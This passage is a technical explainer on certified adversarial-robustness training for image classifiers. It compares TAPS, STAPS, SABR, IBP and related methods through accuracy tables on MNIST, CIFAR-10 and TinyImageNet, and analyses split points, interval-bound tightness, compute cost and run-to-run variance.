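On TinyImageNet at radius 1/255, the weight mattered much less:

| Training | Seconds per sample to certify | Natural | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval loss alone | 0.28 | 25.00% | 19.72% | 19.72% |
| w = 1 | 1.17 | 25.83% | 20.24% | 20.22% |
| w = 5 | 2.34 | 28.34% | 20.94% | 20.82% |
| w = 10 | 4.12 | 28.23% | 21.05% | 20.89% |
| w = 20 | 5.94 | 28.44% | 20.68% | 20.44% |

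Certified accuracy is highest at w = 10, but it is only 0.07 points higher than at w = 5, too small a difference to rank the two from single runs. The results differ more clearly from those on MNIST at w = 20, which lowered certified accuracy by 11 points there but by less than half a point here. One possible reason is that the true balance between the gradients is w · L_IBP / L_TAPS. On a dataset where most samples are misclassified, both losses are large and their ratio may stay close to 1, whereas on MNIST the TAPS loss can become very small while the interval loss does not.

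The original TAPS networks used w = 5 for every dataset and radius, and relied mainly on the split point to control regularisation. For *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues tuned a "TAPS gradient scale", which appears to be w, together with other settings. The best values were 8 for TinyImageNet at 1/255, 5 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 4 for MNIST at 0.1, 3 for MNIST at 0.3 and 2 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the larger radius needed more weight on the interval loss. In the same benchmark, this pattern is stronger for MTL-IBP, De Palma and colleagues' weighted average of an attack loss and the interval loss. Its best weight on the interval loss was between 0.01 and 0.05 at the three small radii and 0.5 at the two large ones.

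## Where should the network be split?

If the attacked segment contains no ReLU layers, the attack adds nothing to the interval bounds, and TAPS reduces to IBP training. If it contains all of them, PGD searches almost the whole network, and the bounds cover at most the first convolution. This is still quite different from ordinary PGD training, because TAPS keeps the full interval loss and runs a separate attack for each wrong class. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues got 75.40% natural and 61.11% certified accuracy with every ReLU layer attacked, whereas PGD training gives about 89% natural accuracy and almost no certificates.

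Moving the cut towards the input lowers the estimate of the worst case. The box at a later cut contains everything that the layers in between can produce from the box at an earlier cut, so even a perfect attack cannot find a higher value from the earlier cut. A real attack must also optimize through more ReLU layers, which can keep it from finding the maximum. A lower estimate constrains the weights less. The size of the reduction depends on how quickly IBP's errors build up from layer to layer.

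### How box errors grow with depth

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* answers this for deep linear networks, which are chains of weight matrices with no ReLUs in between:

f(x) = W_L · … · W₂ · W₁ · x

For an input box of radius ε, one can compare the smallest box that contains every output with the box that IBP computes:

smallest radius = |W_L · … · W₁| ε, IBP radius = |W_L| · … · |W₁| ε

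Multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values gives the smallest box, because positive and negative terms can cancel. IBP takes absolute values in every layer, so nothing cancels. The tightness τ is the radius of the smallest box divided by the radius of the IBP box. It is 1 when IBP is exact and close to 0 when IBP is very loose.

The toy network's first two layers, without the ReLUs, give an example. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the second adds them, which gives 2x₁. The true radius is 2ε, but IBP gives 4ε, so τ is 0.5.

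For two layers with random Gaussian weights and d neurons in between, the ratio of the average radii is

τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/(2d))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With more layers, the errors multiply. If d is the width of the narrowest hidden layer, the tightness of L layers is at most τ(d) raised to the power L/2, rounded down. For d = 500 this gives:

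| Layers bounded | Tightness, at most | IBP box too wide by a factor of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 18 |
| 4 | 0.0031 | 320 |
| 6 | 0.00018 | 5,700 |

Tightness therefore falls exponentially with depth but only with the square root of width. Rescaling the weights does not help, because it changes both radii by the same factor. TAPS uses the initialisation from Shi and colleagues, which keeps the boxes at a constant width from layer to layer but does not make them any tighter relative to the smallest possible box.

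These formulas describe linear networks before training. Adding a ReLU between two wide layers raises tightness by a factor of about √2, and experiments on untrained seven-layer ReLU networks showed the same trends with width and depth.

### What tight boxes cost

IBP training, however, makes the boxes tighter. The same paper proves a version of this for linear networks. Under some restrictive conditions on the gradients, a small step that reduces the extra loss due to the boxes cannot lower their tightness.

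In a ReLU network, one can measure tightness near a given image by treating each ReLU as permanently on or off, which makes the network linear there. The team did this for a four-layer CIFAR-10 network trained in different ways:

| Training | Tightness at 2/255 | Tightness at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| COLT | 0.009 | 0.057 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 0.977 |

The IBP box was hundreds of times too wide or worse after PGD training, but only about 2% too wide after IBP training at 8/255.

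Tight boxes restrict what a network can compute. Two linear layers have τ = 1 only if all the paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign, so that none cancel. When this holds and no weight is zero, the signs in one row and one column of the combined matrix determine all the others. In a 10 × 10 matrix, only 19 of the 100 signs are then free.

This restriction does more harm in deeper networks. When the team trained networks with 3 to 13 layers using IBP at 2/255, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers. Tightness fell up to that depth and then rose again, which the team interprets as a sign that the deeper networks needed stronger constraints. Widening a seven-layer network kept improving the results up to the largest size tested, 16 times the standard width.

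Attacking the later layers removes most of the pressure on them to have tight bounds, since only the interval loss, which has a small weight, still penalizes loose bounds there. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with STAPS, a variant of TAPS that starts from a smaller input region, attacking more ReLU layers lowered tightness and raised both natural and certified accuracy.

### The cost of a larger attack

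In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues estimate the computation that TAPS needs for each batch as

2t + K · (M + 1) · (T − t)

An ordinary training step on the whole network uses an amount of compute T, of which t goes to the bounded segment. In certified training, the bounded segment needs only twice its ordinary compute, or 2t, while the attacked segment needs K(M + 1) times its ordinary compute, or K(M + 1)(T − t), where K is the number of classes and M is the number of attack steps, including restarts.

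With ten classes and 20 attack steps, TAPS takes about 12 times as much computation as ordinary training if the attacked segment accounts for 5% of an ordinary step, and 106 times as much if it accounts for half. With 200 classes, as on TinyImageNet, even the 5% segment raises this to 212 times.

### CIFAR-10

Mao and colleagues trained the seven-layer network CNN7 with each possible number of attacked ReLU layers, from none to all six. They certified each network with MN-BaB and also recorded how many samples IBP alone could certify. At 2/255 the results were these:

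| ReLU layers attacked | Natural | Certified, MN-BaB | Certified, IBP | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.27% | 56.14% | 53.54% | 56.32% |
| 1 | 70.10% | 57.48% | 41.86% | 57.78% |
| 2 | 70.74% | 57.39% | 40.24% | 57.83% |
| 3 | 71.88% | 58.23% | 34.41% | 58.89% |
| 4 | 72.45% | 59.47% | 31.88% | 60.38% |
| 5 | 75.09% | 61.56% | 24.36% | 63.00% |
| 6 | 75.40% | 61.11% | 24.90% | 62.73% |

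Natural accuracy keeps rising as more layers are attacked, by 8 points in total. Certified accuracy measured with MN-BaB rises by more than 5 points up to five attacked layers. Over the same range, IBP loses more than half of its certificates, because training no longer requires narrow intervals in the later layers. Someone who could only use IBP for certification would do best with no attacked layers in every setting for which the paper lists IBP's results by split.

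Networks also become harder for MN-BaB to verify as the attacked segment grows. The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy widens from 0.18 points with no attacked layers to 1.62 with six. This is still small, so almost all of the added robustness at this radius is provable.

At 8/255 the pattern is different:

| ReLU layers attacked | Natural | Certified, MN-BaB | Certified, IBP | Adversarial |
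|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.15% | 34.60% | 34.26% | 34.63% |
| 1 | 49.76% | 35.10% | 32.92% | 35.29% |
| 2 | 47.28% | 33.12% | 28.94% | 33.54% |
| 3 | 48.76% | 33.12% | 29.14% | 33.50% |
| 4 | 50.19% | 34.35% | 29.14% | 34.78% |
| 5 | 50.20% | 33.72% | 28.83% | 34.33% |
| 6 | 51.03% | 34.44% | 29.97% | 35.25% |

Attacking one layer improves natural, adversarial and certified accuracy, but attacking a second lowers all three below the level of IBP training. They partly recover as more layers are attacked, but certified accuracy with two or more attacked layers never returns to the 34.60% achieved with none.

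### MNIST and TinyImageNet

On MNIST, the split has much less effect on certified accuracy under MN-BaB, which varies by less than a point at either radius:

| ReLU layers attacked | Natural, 0.1 | MN-BaB, 0.1 | IBP, 0.1 | Natural, 0.3 | MN-BaB, 0.3 | IBP, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.87% | 98.13% | 97.83% | 97.60% | 93.15% | 93.08% |
| 1 | 99.06% | 98.31% | 96.27% | 97.94% | 93.62% | 92.76% |
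| 2 | 99.16% | 98.25% | 87.82% | 98.16% | 93.55% | 91.85% |
| 3 | 99.19% | 98.39% | 62.83% | 98.63% | 93.03% | 89.40% |
| 4 | 99.28% | 98.03% | 4.75% | 98.70% | 93.44% | 89.52% |
| 5 | 99.22% | 98.17% | 9.76% | 98.63% | 93.26% | 89.15% |
| 6 | 99.09% | 98.27% | 81.89% | 98.88% | 92.70% | 85.03% |

At radius 0.3, adversarial accuracy rises from 93.37% with no attacked layers to 95.11% with six, but certified accuracy is highest with one attacked layer. As with a large weight w, the extra robustness is probably real but too hard for MN-BaB to prove within its time limit.

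At radius 0.1, the IBP results fall to 4.75% with four attacked layers, as one would expect if the bounds keep getting looser, but oddly rise to 81.89% with six. Mao and colleagues do not comment on this rise. Natural accuracy drops from 99.28% to 99.09% over the same range, which would fit with the interval loss regaining some of its influence, but the experiment does not test this.

On TinyImageNet, the team tried attacking only one or two layers. Attacking two layers instead of one raised certified accuracy from 20.82% to 20.84%, or two more images in every 10,000, but lowered natural accuracy from 28.34% to 27.02%. It also increased training time from 3.5 days to almost 11.

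### The drop at 8/255

Mao and colleagues suggest two causes for the drop on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The interval loss may begin to dominate training, and a larger attacked segment may be harder to train.

They tested for the second cause with TAPS accuracy (the accuracy on latent adversarial examples), which can be computed for any split, not just the one used in training. If training works, a network trained with three attacked layers should have the highest TAPS accuracy when the test also attacks three layers, because its training aimed for something close to this. MNIST and CIFAR-10 at 2/255 followed this pattern. But at 8/255, the network trained with one attacked layer scored best at every split.

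Weights that do better on the three-layer test therefore exist, but training with three attacked layers did not find them, while training with one did. Jovanović and colleagues used similar reasoning to show that the hybrid box's problem was optimisation.

The argument is weaker here because training does not directly optimise TAPS accuracy. The training loss also includes the interval loss, and a network can have a lower loss than another but classify fewer points correctly. Overfitting could have a similar effect if a network fits the three-layer objective well on its training images but does worse on new ones.

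Even if optimisation is to blame, the test does not show what makes it hard. PGD might be too weak to attack effectively through several ReLU layers, the gradient connector might pass back misleading gradients, or training might need more epochs. Starting from the network trained with one attacked layer and continuing with a deeper attack could reveal more. If the result stayed good, the difficulty would lie in reaching such weights from the usual starting point. The paper does not report this experiment. Optimisation difficulty alone does not explain the results either, because it should increase with every attacked layer, whereas accuracy is lowest at two or three attacked layers and higher at six.

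The IBP results give little support to the other suggested cause, that the interval loss dominates training. If it did, IBP should certify nearly as many samples as it does after IBP training, but its certified accuracy falls from 34.26% with no attacked layers to 28.94% with two.

The tightness results offer another reason why attacking more layers gains so little at this radius. After IBP training at 8/255, the boxes are already almost exact, so an attack can remove hardly any overestimation. TAPS can only help by leading training to a network with looser boxes and less constrained weights, and such networks are not reliably better at large radii. Mao and colleagues compared six certified training methods in *CTBENCH* and found that lower tightness always went with higher certified accuracy at the small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but that there was no clear relationship at the large radii.

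### The splits that TAPS uses

For their main results, Mao and colleagues chose these splits:

| Dataset | Radius | ReLU layers attacked | Training time | Certification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3 | 11.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1 | 3.4 hours | 11.6 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5 | 39 hours | 46 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1 | 7.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 1 | 85 hours | 6.5 hours |

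The team attacks one layer by default and describes the split as a setting that can be tuned for further gains. The default is a sensible starting point because it takes little compute and never did worse than IBP training in these experiments. At 2/255, however, it improves certified accuracy only about a quarter as much as attacking five layers does.

*CTBENCH* does not settle whether these splits are the best. Mao and colleagues retuned the weight w and several other settings for that benchmark but kept the splits from the original TAPS paper. The best split could well depend on w, since both control how strongly training pushes for tight intervals.

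### TAPS accuracy as a shortcut

Certifying a single CIFAR-10 network took up to 46 hours, so Mao and colleagues used TAPS accuracy to choose between models and to decide which epoch's weights to keep. Shi and colleagues had used IBP accuracy to choose the epoch. IBP accuracy would be a poor guide for TAPS, because at 2/255 the network with five attacked layers has the lowest IBP accuracy but the highest certified accuracy.

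TAPS accuracy correlates closely with certified accuracy and even more closely with adversarial accuracy (0.96 on MNIST and 0.999 on CIFAR-10), which suggests that it is an excellent substitute. The CIFAR-10 correlations are weaker evidence, however, because they pool networks from both radii, whose certified accuracies are about 25 points apart. A gap that large can produce a correlation close to 1 even if TAPS accuracy cannot rank networks trained at the same radius.

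The gap between TAPS accuracy and certified accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1 point on CIFAR-10. TAPS accuracy is therefore precise enough to show that attacking five layers is better than attacking none at 2/255, where certified accuracy differs by 5.4 points. It is not precise enough to choose between five and six layers, which differ by 0.45 points, or between most of the splits at 8/255.

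Measuring each network's TAPS accuracy at its own split also makes the networks hard to compare, because the split changes the test. An earlier split gives the attack a less inflated region but more layers to get through. Testing all the networks at the same split, as in the experiment on training difficulty, avoids this problem.

### How far to trust small differences

Most of the results by split appear to come from single runs, because some of the experiments took up to ten days on a graphics card. Mao and colleagues repeated TAPS training three times in three settings, each with the chosen split:

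| Setting | ReLU layers attacked | Certified, main result | Certified, mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3 | 98.39% | 98.28% ± 0.10 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1 | 93.62% | 93.57% ± 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 | 35.10% | 34.57% ± 0.46 |

The main result is above the mean each time, probably because results in this literature are the best of three runs with different random seeds, as Mao and colleagues note in *CTBENCH*. If the 35.10% run at 8/255 is one of the three repeats, the other two averaged 34.3%. That is slightly below the results for the networks with four and six attacked layers, and below the 34.60% for the network with none.

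The peak at one attacked layer may therefore be luck. *CTBENCH*, using three seeds for each method, reports a certified accuracy of 34.99% ± 0.28 for IBP and 34.89% ± 0.40 for TAPS with one attacked layer, so there is no sign that TAPS does better. The drop at two and three layers is more convincing, because both networks reached only 33.12%, about three standard deviations below the mean for one layer.

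At 2/255, variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the overall trend. Attacking five layers instead of none gains 5.4 points, many times the variation between seeds in *CTBENCH*, which was 0.68 points for IBP and 0.09 for TAPS. But on MNIST at 0.1, the chosen split beats the default by only 0.08 points, which is less than one standard deviation. Training there also took more than three times as long as at 0.3, where TAPS uses the default split.

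Choosing the split by its test results adds a further upward bias. In all four MNIST and CIFAR-10 settings, the chosen split is the one with the highest certified accuracy of seven, and the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high. Kaulen and colleagues measured this kind of bias for other certified training methods on CIFAR-10. Networks tuned on images held out from the training set always did worse on the test set than networks tuned on the test set itself.

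They also object to ranking settings by certified accuracy alone, and the choice of split shows why. On MNIST at 0.3, attacking four layers instead of one lowers certified accuracy by 0.18 points but raises natural accuracy by 0.76. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, attacking six layers instead of one lowers certified accuracy by 0.66 points and raises natural accuracy by 1.27. Someone who cares about accuracy on unaltered images might reasonably prefer attacking more layers in both cases, if the longer training is acceptable.

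## What does STAPS gain by starting from a smaller input region?

TAPS reduces over-regularisation only in the later layers. The bounded segment still receives the whole input ball, so its boxes are as wide as in IBP training. SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, reduces over-regularisation by starting from a smaller input region, without splitting the network. STAPS combines SABR with TAPS.

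### How SABR places a small box

For each training image, SABR runs PGD on the whole network and finds an adversarial input x* in the ball of radius ε. It then places a smaller box around that input, with radius

τ = λε, where the ratio λ lies between 0 and 1

A box centred on x* could stick out of the ball, so SABR clips each coordinate of the centre to within ε − τ of the original image. The box then fits inside the ball and still contains x*. The SABR loss is the interval loss computed from this box, which equals the ordinary interval loss at λ = 1 and the PGD loss at λ = 0.

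In the two-input toy network, where ε is 1, the worst input is (1, 1) and the true maximum of d is −3. With λ = 0.4, SABR moves the centre to (0.6, 0.6) and propagates the box in which each input ranges from 0.2 to 1. IBP then gives an upper bound of −0.6 on d, compared with 2 for the full ball.

The box has to be in the right place. On the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, Müller and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the centre, all with λ = 0.05:

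| Centre of the box | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack, clipped (SABR) | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| PGD attack, not clipped | 80.0% | 61.9% |
| Single-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| Original image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| Random | 84.1% | 28.3% |

A small box without an attack loses more than half of the certified accuracy. A weak attack loses only about 3 points.

Because of the ReLUs, shrinking the input box can shrink the output box by a larger factor. Take a neuron whose input interval is centred at −1. With a radius of 3, the interval is [−4, 2], and the ReLU turns it into [0, 2], which has radius 1. Halving the input radius gives an output of [0, 0.5], whose radius is a quarter as large. Müller and colleagues proved that the mean output radius grows faster than the input radius whenever negative centres are more common than positive ones of the same size. They observed this imbalance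 in trained networks.

SABR networks also keep more neurons active than IBP networks do. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, 35.9% of the ReLUs were active on unaltered images, compared with 26.2% after IBP training and 36.5% after PGD training. Yet only 3.67% were unstable over the whole perturbation ball, compared with 65.5% after PGD training, so a complete verifier could still handle the SABR network.

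### One ratio for all the layers

Boxes grow exponentially with depth, whatever their starting size. If every layer widened them fivefold, a box that started at a tenth of the ball's width would be wider than the ball after two layers. Mao and colleagues argue that choosing λ in SABR therefore involves a trade-off. With a small λ, the boxes in the early layers are so narrow that training does little to keep those layers' bounds tight, yet the boxes have still grown too wide by the later layers. A larger λ corrects the problem in the early layers but makes the later boxes even wider.

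Müller and colleagues measured how much each layer of a CIFAR-10 network widens a box on average, and their results fit only part of this argument. In the first convolution, the factor was 0.73 after SABR training and 4.56 after PGD training. In the last layer, the factors were 34.3 and 40.1, respectively. SABR had tightened the early layers far more than the later ones, which would be unexpected if it regularised them too little. But narrower boxes in an early layer also help every layer after it, so pressure to tighten the later layers could have caused much of this effect. The figures do not show whether the early layers had too little regularisation or too much.

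### STAPS step by step

Since TAPS relieves only the later layers, Mao and colleagues combined it with SABR to spread the reduction over the whole network. For each training image, STAPS computes its loss as follows:

1. PGD attacks the whole network from the input, and STAPS places a box of radius τ around the result, exactly as SABR does.
2. IBP carries this small box through the bounded segment to the split point.
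3. For each wrong class, a second PGD attack searches the box at the split point for the largest logit difference. The largest values found go into the cross-entropy formula, as in TAPS.
4. IBP also carries the same small box through the rest of the network, which gives the SABR loss.
5. STAPS multiplies the loss from the latent attacks by the SABR loss, which takes the place of the full interval loss in TAPS.

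Gradients reach the bounded segment through the same connector as in TAPS, and the weight w again balances the two parts of the product.

The last step removes the only term in the TAPS product that covers every allowed input. This shows in the networks that Mao and colleagues trained for *CTBENCH* at 2/255, where IBP alone certified 28.22% of samples after TAPS training, 12.12% after SABR training and 0.72% after STAPS training. STAPS is therefore a poor choice at this radius for someone who needs fast certificates from IBP, although MN-BaB certified 64.21% of samples on the STAPS network.

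### Two ways to underestimate the worst case

The TAPS estimate can be too low only if the latent attack misses the worst point in its box. With STAPS, the small input box can also miss the worst input. The toy network shows the difference. Suppose that the input attack either finds the worst input (1, 1) or starts at (0, −0.5) and gets stuck at (1, −0.5). With λ = 0.4 and a cut after the first hidden layer, the estimates of the largest d are:

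| Method | Attack reaches (1, 1) | Attack stops at (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full IBP | 2 | 2 |
| TAPS | −1 | −1 |
| SABR | −0.6 | −2.8 |
| STAPS | −2.2 | −3.4 |
| True value | −3 | −3 |

STAPS comes closest to the true value when the input attack is good, but its estimate is too low when the attack is bad, even though the latent attack finds the exact maximum in its box. SABR started from the same misplaced box but stayed above −3 because IBP's overestimation in the later layers happened to offset the error. STAPS removes much of that overestimation, so it has less protection against a poor input attack.

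The latent attack in STAPS can add a second error if it gets stuck and returns a lower loss than the input attack already found at x*. SABR avoids this error because its box contains x*, so its loss is never below the loss at x*.

At 2/255, SABR also deliberately shrinks the bounds by multiplying the output interval of each unstable ReLU by 0.8, so [0, 2] becomes [0, 1.6]. The resulting bounds can exclude values that inputs in the small box produce. Mao and colleagues used the same factor for STAPS in *CTBENCH*.

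Training with a low estimate of the worst-case loss does not necessarily produce a worse network. De Palma and colleagues compared the training losses of SABR and two other methods with an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed by branch-and-bound. The networks with the best balance of accuracy and robustness had training losses above this bound at 2/255 but below it at 8/255. Since the bound can be too high, the losses at 8/255 may not all have been below the true worst case.

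### How much pressure remains on the later layers

Mao and colleagues tested whether a small input box is enough to reduce the looseness of IBP's bounds in the later layers. For networks trained with different methods, they started from the same box at the split point and bounded the output twice, once by continuing with IBP and once by running PGD through the attacked segment. Both calculations share the bounded segment, so any difference between them arises in the later layers. They did this for the full ball, which compares IBP with TAPS, and for the small box, which compares SABR with STAPS.

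In the toy network, the difference is 3 for the full ball (2 against −1) and 1.6 for the small box (−0.6 against −2.2). The small box reduces the excess from the later layers but does not remove it. Similarly, Mao and colleagues found that in trained networks the differences had nearly the same distribution for both input regions, apart from their scale.

The difference also depended on the training method. It was much smaller in SABR networks than in TAPS networks, and largest in STAPS networks. Training that penalises loose intervals in the later layers should leave little difference between IBP and PGD there, so SABR still penalises those intervals considerably even though it starts from a small box.

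This supports half of the case for STAPS, since it shows that the latent attack relieves pressure on layers where SABR does not, but it provides no evidence about the early layers. A large difference also doesn't make a network better in itself, because a network with no pressure towards tight bounds could have one too and be impossible to certify. Only the accuracies can show whether the extra freedom is useful.

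### SABR, TAPS and STAPS compared

Mao and colleagues trained TAPS and STAPS on CNN7 and took the SABR results from Müller and colleagues, who used the same architecture. Each cell gives natural accuracy first and certified accuracy second:

| Dataset and radius | SABR | TAPS | STAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.23% / 98.22% | 99.19% / 98.39% | 99.15% / 98.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.75% / 93.40% | 97.94% / 93.62% | 98.53% / 93.51% |
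| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.24% / 62.84% | 75.09% / 61.56% | 79.76% / 62.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.38% / 35.13% | 49.76% / 35.10% | 52.82% / 34.65% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.85% / 20.46% | 28.34% / 20.82% | 28.98% / 22.16% |

STAPS has higher certified accuracy than SABR in four of the five settings, but it beats TAPS in only two. Its natural accuracy is higher than that of TAPS in every setting except MNIST at 0.1.

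At 2/255, STAPS clearly beats TAPS, by 4.7 points in natural accuracy and 1.4 in certified accuracy. Its lead over SABR is only 0.14 points in certified accuracy, and the mean of three STAPS runs, 62.72% with a standard deviation of 0.23, is slightly below SABR's published result. Müller and colleagues also list 62.57% for SABR in another table. These figures don't show which of the two methods is better, and most of the gain over TAPS seems to come from the small input box, which SABR also uses.

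STAPS's 0.45-point deficit to TAPS at 8/255 is equally uncertain, because the TAPS mean over three runs was 34.57%, below the 34.65% for STAPS. STAPS also has the highest natural accuracy of the three methods at this radius. Kaulen and colleagues stress that λ itself trades natural accuracy against certified accuracy, so comparing one configuration per method is weak evidence of which is better.

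STAPS's strongest result is on TinyImageNet, where its certified accuracy is 1.7 points higher than SABR's and 1.3 points higher than TAPS's. Part of the lead may reflect poor tuning of SABR, since De Palma and colleagues markedly improved on its published TinyImageNet results when they tuned it themselves. The lead shrank but did not disappear when Mao and colleagues retuned all three methods for *CTBENCH*.

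### Settings and running times

For the original results, Mao and colleagues used these settings for STAPS:

| Dataset and radius | ReLU layers attacked | τ/ε | w | Training | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 5.5 hours | 3.6 hours |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 5 | 6.6 hours | 35 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 13 hours | 111 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 | 0.7 | 5 | 14 hours | 22 hours |
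| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2 | 0.6 | 5 | 239 hours | 9.8 hours |

The ratios match SABR's except on TinyImageNet, where SABR used 0.4. The splits differ more from those of TAPS, which attacked three ReLU layers on MNIST at 0.1 and five on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while STAPS attacked one in both cases.

A small box and a long attacked segment both lower the loss estimate, so they partly substitute for each other. TAPS has to attack five layers at 2/255 to remove enough overestimation. STAPS removes much of it at the input, and also attacking a long segment could lower the estimate too far for training to make the network certifiable. The lower weight w at 2/255 fits this explanation, because it gives the SABR loss more influence. The retuning for *CTBENCH* fits too. The chosen ratio at 8/255 was 0.7 for SABR but 0.9 for STAPS, so a larger box worked better when a latent attack was already lowering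 the estimate.

This tendency did not hold on TinyImageNet, where STAPS attacked two layers and TAPS only one. Training time is another reason to keep the attacked segment short. Attacking a second layer on TinyImageNet raised the certified accuracy of STAPS from 22.04% to 22.16% and its natural accuracy from 28.75% to 28.98%, but training took ten days instead of four.

For each batch, the input attack adds the computation of M + 1 ordinary training steps to that of TAPS, where M is the number of attack steps. With ten classes, 20 attack steps and an attacked segment that accounts for 5% of an ordinary step, STAPS needs about 33 times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with 12 times for TAPS and 22 times for SABR. STAPS can still train faster than TAPS if it attacks a shorter segment. At 2/255, STAPS took 13 hours to train, while TAPS, which attacked five layers, took 39.

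That advantage reverses in certification, where MN-BaB needed 111 hours for the STAPS network at 2/255 and 46 for the TAPS network. Results for the *CTBENCH* networks suggest two reasons. First, CROWN-IBP, a quick check that runs before MN-BaB, certified 50.14% of samples on the TAPS network but only 30.92% on the STAPS network, which left many more for the slower MN-BaB. Second, up to 2.64% of the STAPS network's neurons were unstable, compared with 1.68% for TAPS, so MN-BaB had more cases to split.

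## How do the trained networks compare with those of other methods?

When Mao and colleagues presented TAPS in 2023, they compared it with published results for COLT and for Shi and colleagues' version of IBP. Each cell gives natural accuracy first and certified accuracy second:

| Dataset and radius | COLT | IBP | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.2% / 97.1% | 98.84% / 97.95% | 99.19% / 98.39% |
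| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.3% / 85.7% | 97.67% / 93.10% | 97.94% / 93.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.4% / 60.5% | 66.84% / 52.85% | 75.09% / 61.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.7% / 27.5% | 48.94% / 34.97% | 49.76% / 35.10% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | not reported | 25.92% / 17.87% | 28.34% / 20.82% |

TAPS has the highest certified accuracy in every row. It leads COLT by almost 8 points at the larger radius on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but by only about a point at the smaller one, and COLT has higher natural accuracy on CIFAR-10.

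The lead over COLT is weak evidence for joint training, because COLT's figures come from smaller networks and a different verifier. CNN7 has over 10 million parameters, about five times as many as COLT's network for 2/255. Changing the verifier alone may reverse the ranking at that radius, since De Palma and colleagues certified 61.88% of samples when they reran COLT with a newer one.

At the larger radii, the method's lead over COLT is too large to be due to the verifier alone. But IBP also beats COLT by over 7 points there, without a latent attack or a gradient connector, so a lead of that size can't be attributed to the connector. Joint training may well matter, since IBP also trains all its layers together.

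The quoted IBP figures are also misleading. TAPS's lead over IBP shrinks from 8.7 points to 5.4 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and from 3 points to 1.1 on TinyImageNet, when it is compared with the IBP networks that Mao and colleagues trained themselves.

IBP-R, which does not split the network, also did slightly better than TAPS at 2/255, with 61.97% certified accuracy, but at 8/255 it was only about level with COLT.

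### Retraining every method under the same conditions

For *CTBENCH*, published at ICML 2025, Mao and colleagues implemented six certified training methods in one library. They trained CNN7 with each method and certified every network with MN-BaB, allowing 1,000 seconds per sample. They also tuned each method by grid search for the highest certified accuracy.

The newest of the six is MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted sum of the loss from a PGD attack on the input and the interval loss:

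L = (1 − α) · L_PGD + α · L_IBP

The team also corrected two faults in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation. CNN7 has a batch-normalisation layer before every ReLU. This layer subtracts a mean from each neuron's values and divides the result by a standard deviation. These statistics usually come from the current batch of images during training, and from averages accumulated over many batches afterwards. The best practice in certified training is to compute the statistics on the unaltered images and reuse them for the interval bounds.

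When a batch does not fit into a graphics card's memory, the program processes it in pieces and adds up the gradients before updating the weights. One fault in earlier programs was that they computed separate statistics for each piece, which made the statistics less reliable and removed the benefit of a large batch. The CTBENCH library computes them once for the full batch, which adds little overhead.

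The other fault is that the statistics changed partway through an update. Earlier programs typically ran the PGD attack with the accumulated averages but computed the loss on unaltered images with the current batch's statistics. Changing the statistics changes the function a network computes, so the two losses came from different networks and training could not properly combine them. CTBENCH uses the current batch's statistics throughout, including for the attack. Training can then include some of the ordinary loss on unaltered images, which considerably improved both natural and certified accuracy at small radii. For TAPS on MNIST at radius 0.1, the best weight for this loss was 0.3.

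Mao and colleagues warn that the improvement from these corrections cannot be fully separated from the improvement from tuning, because the corrections created new settings to tune. For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the new library, and tuning raised this to 93.80%, so tuning mattered more. The corrections seem to have mattered more than tuning for a smaller five-layer network, which the team trained with identical settings in the new library and an older one. IBP reached 92.88% in the new library and 81.81% in the old one, while MTL-IBP reached 92.49% in the new and 91.45% in the old.

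### Results of the benchmark

Natural accuracy again comes first in each cell:

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.87% / 98.26% | 98.54% / 93.80% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94% / 98.21% | 98.48% / 93.90% | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
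| SABR | 99.08% / 98.40% | 98.66% / 93.68% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS | 99.16% / 98.52% | 98.56% / 93.95% | 74.44% / 61.27% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 28.64% / 21.58% |
| STAPS | 99.11% / 98.47% | 98.74% / 93.64% | 77.05% / 64.21% | 51.49% / 35.11% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
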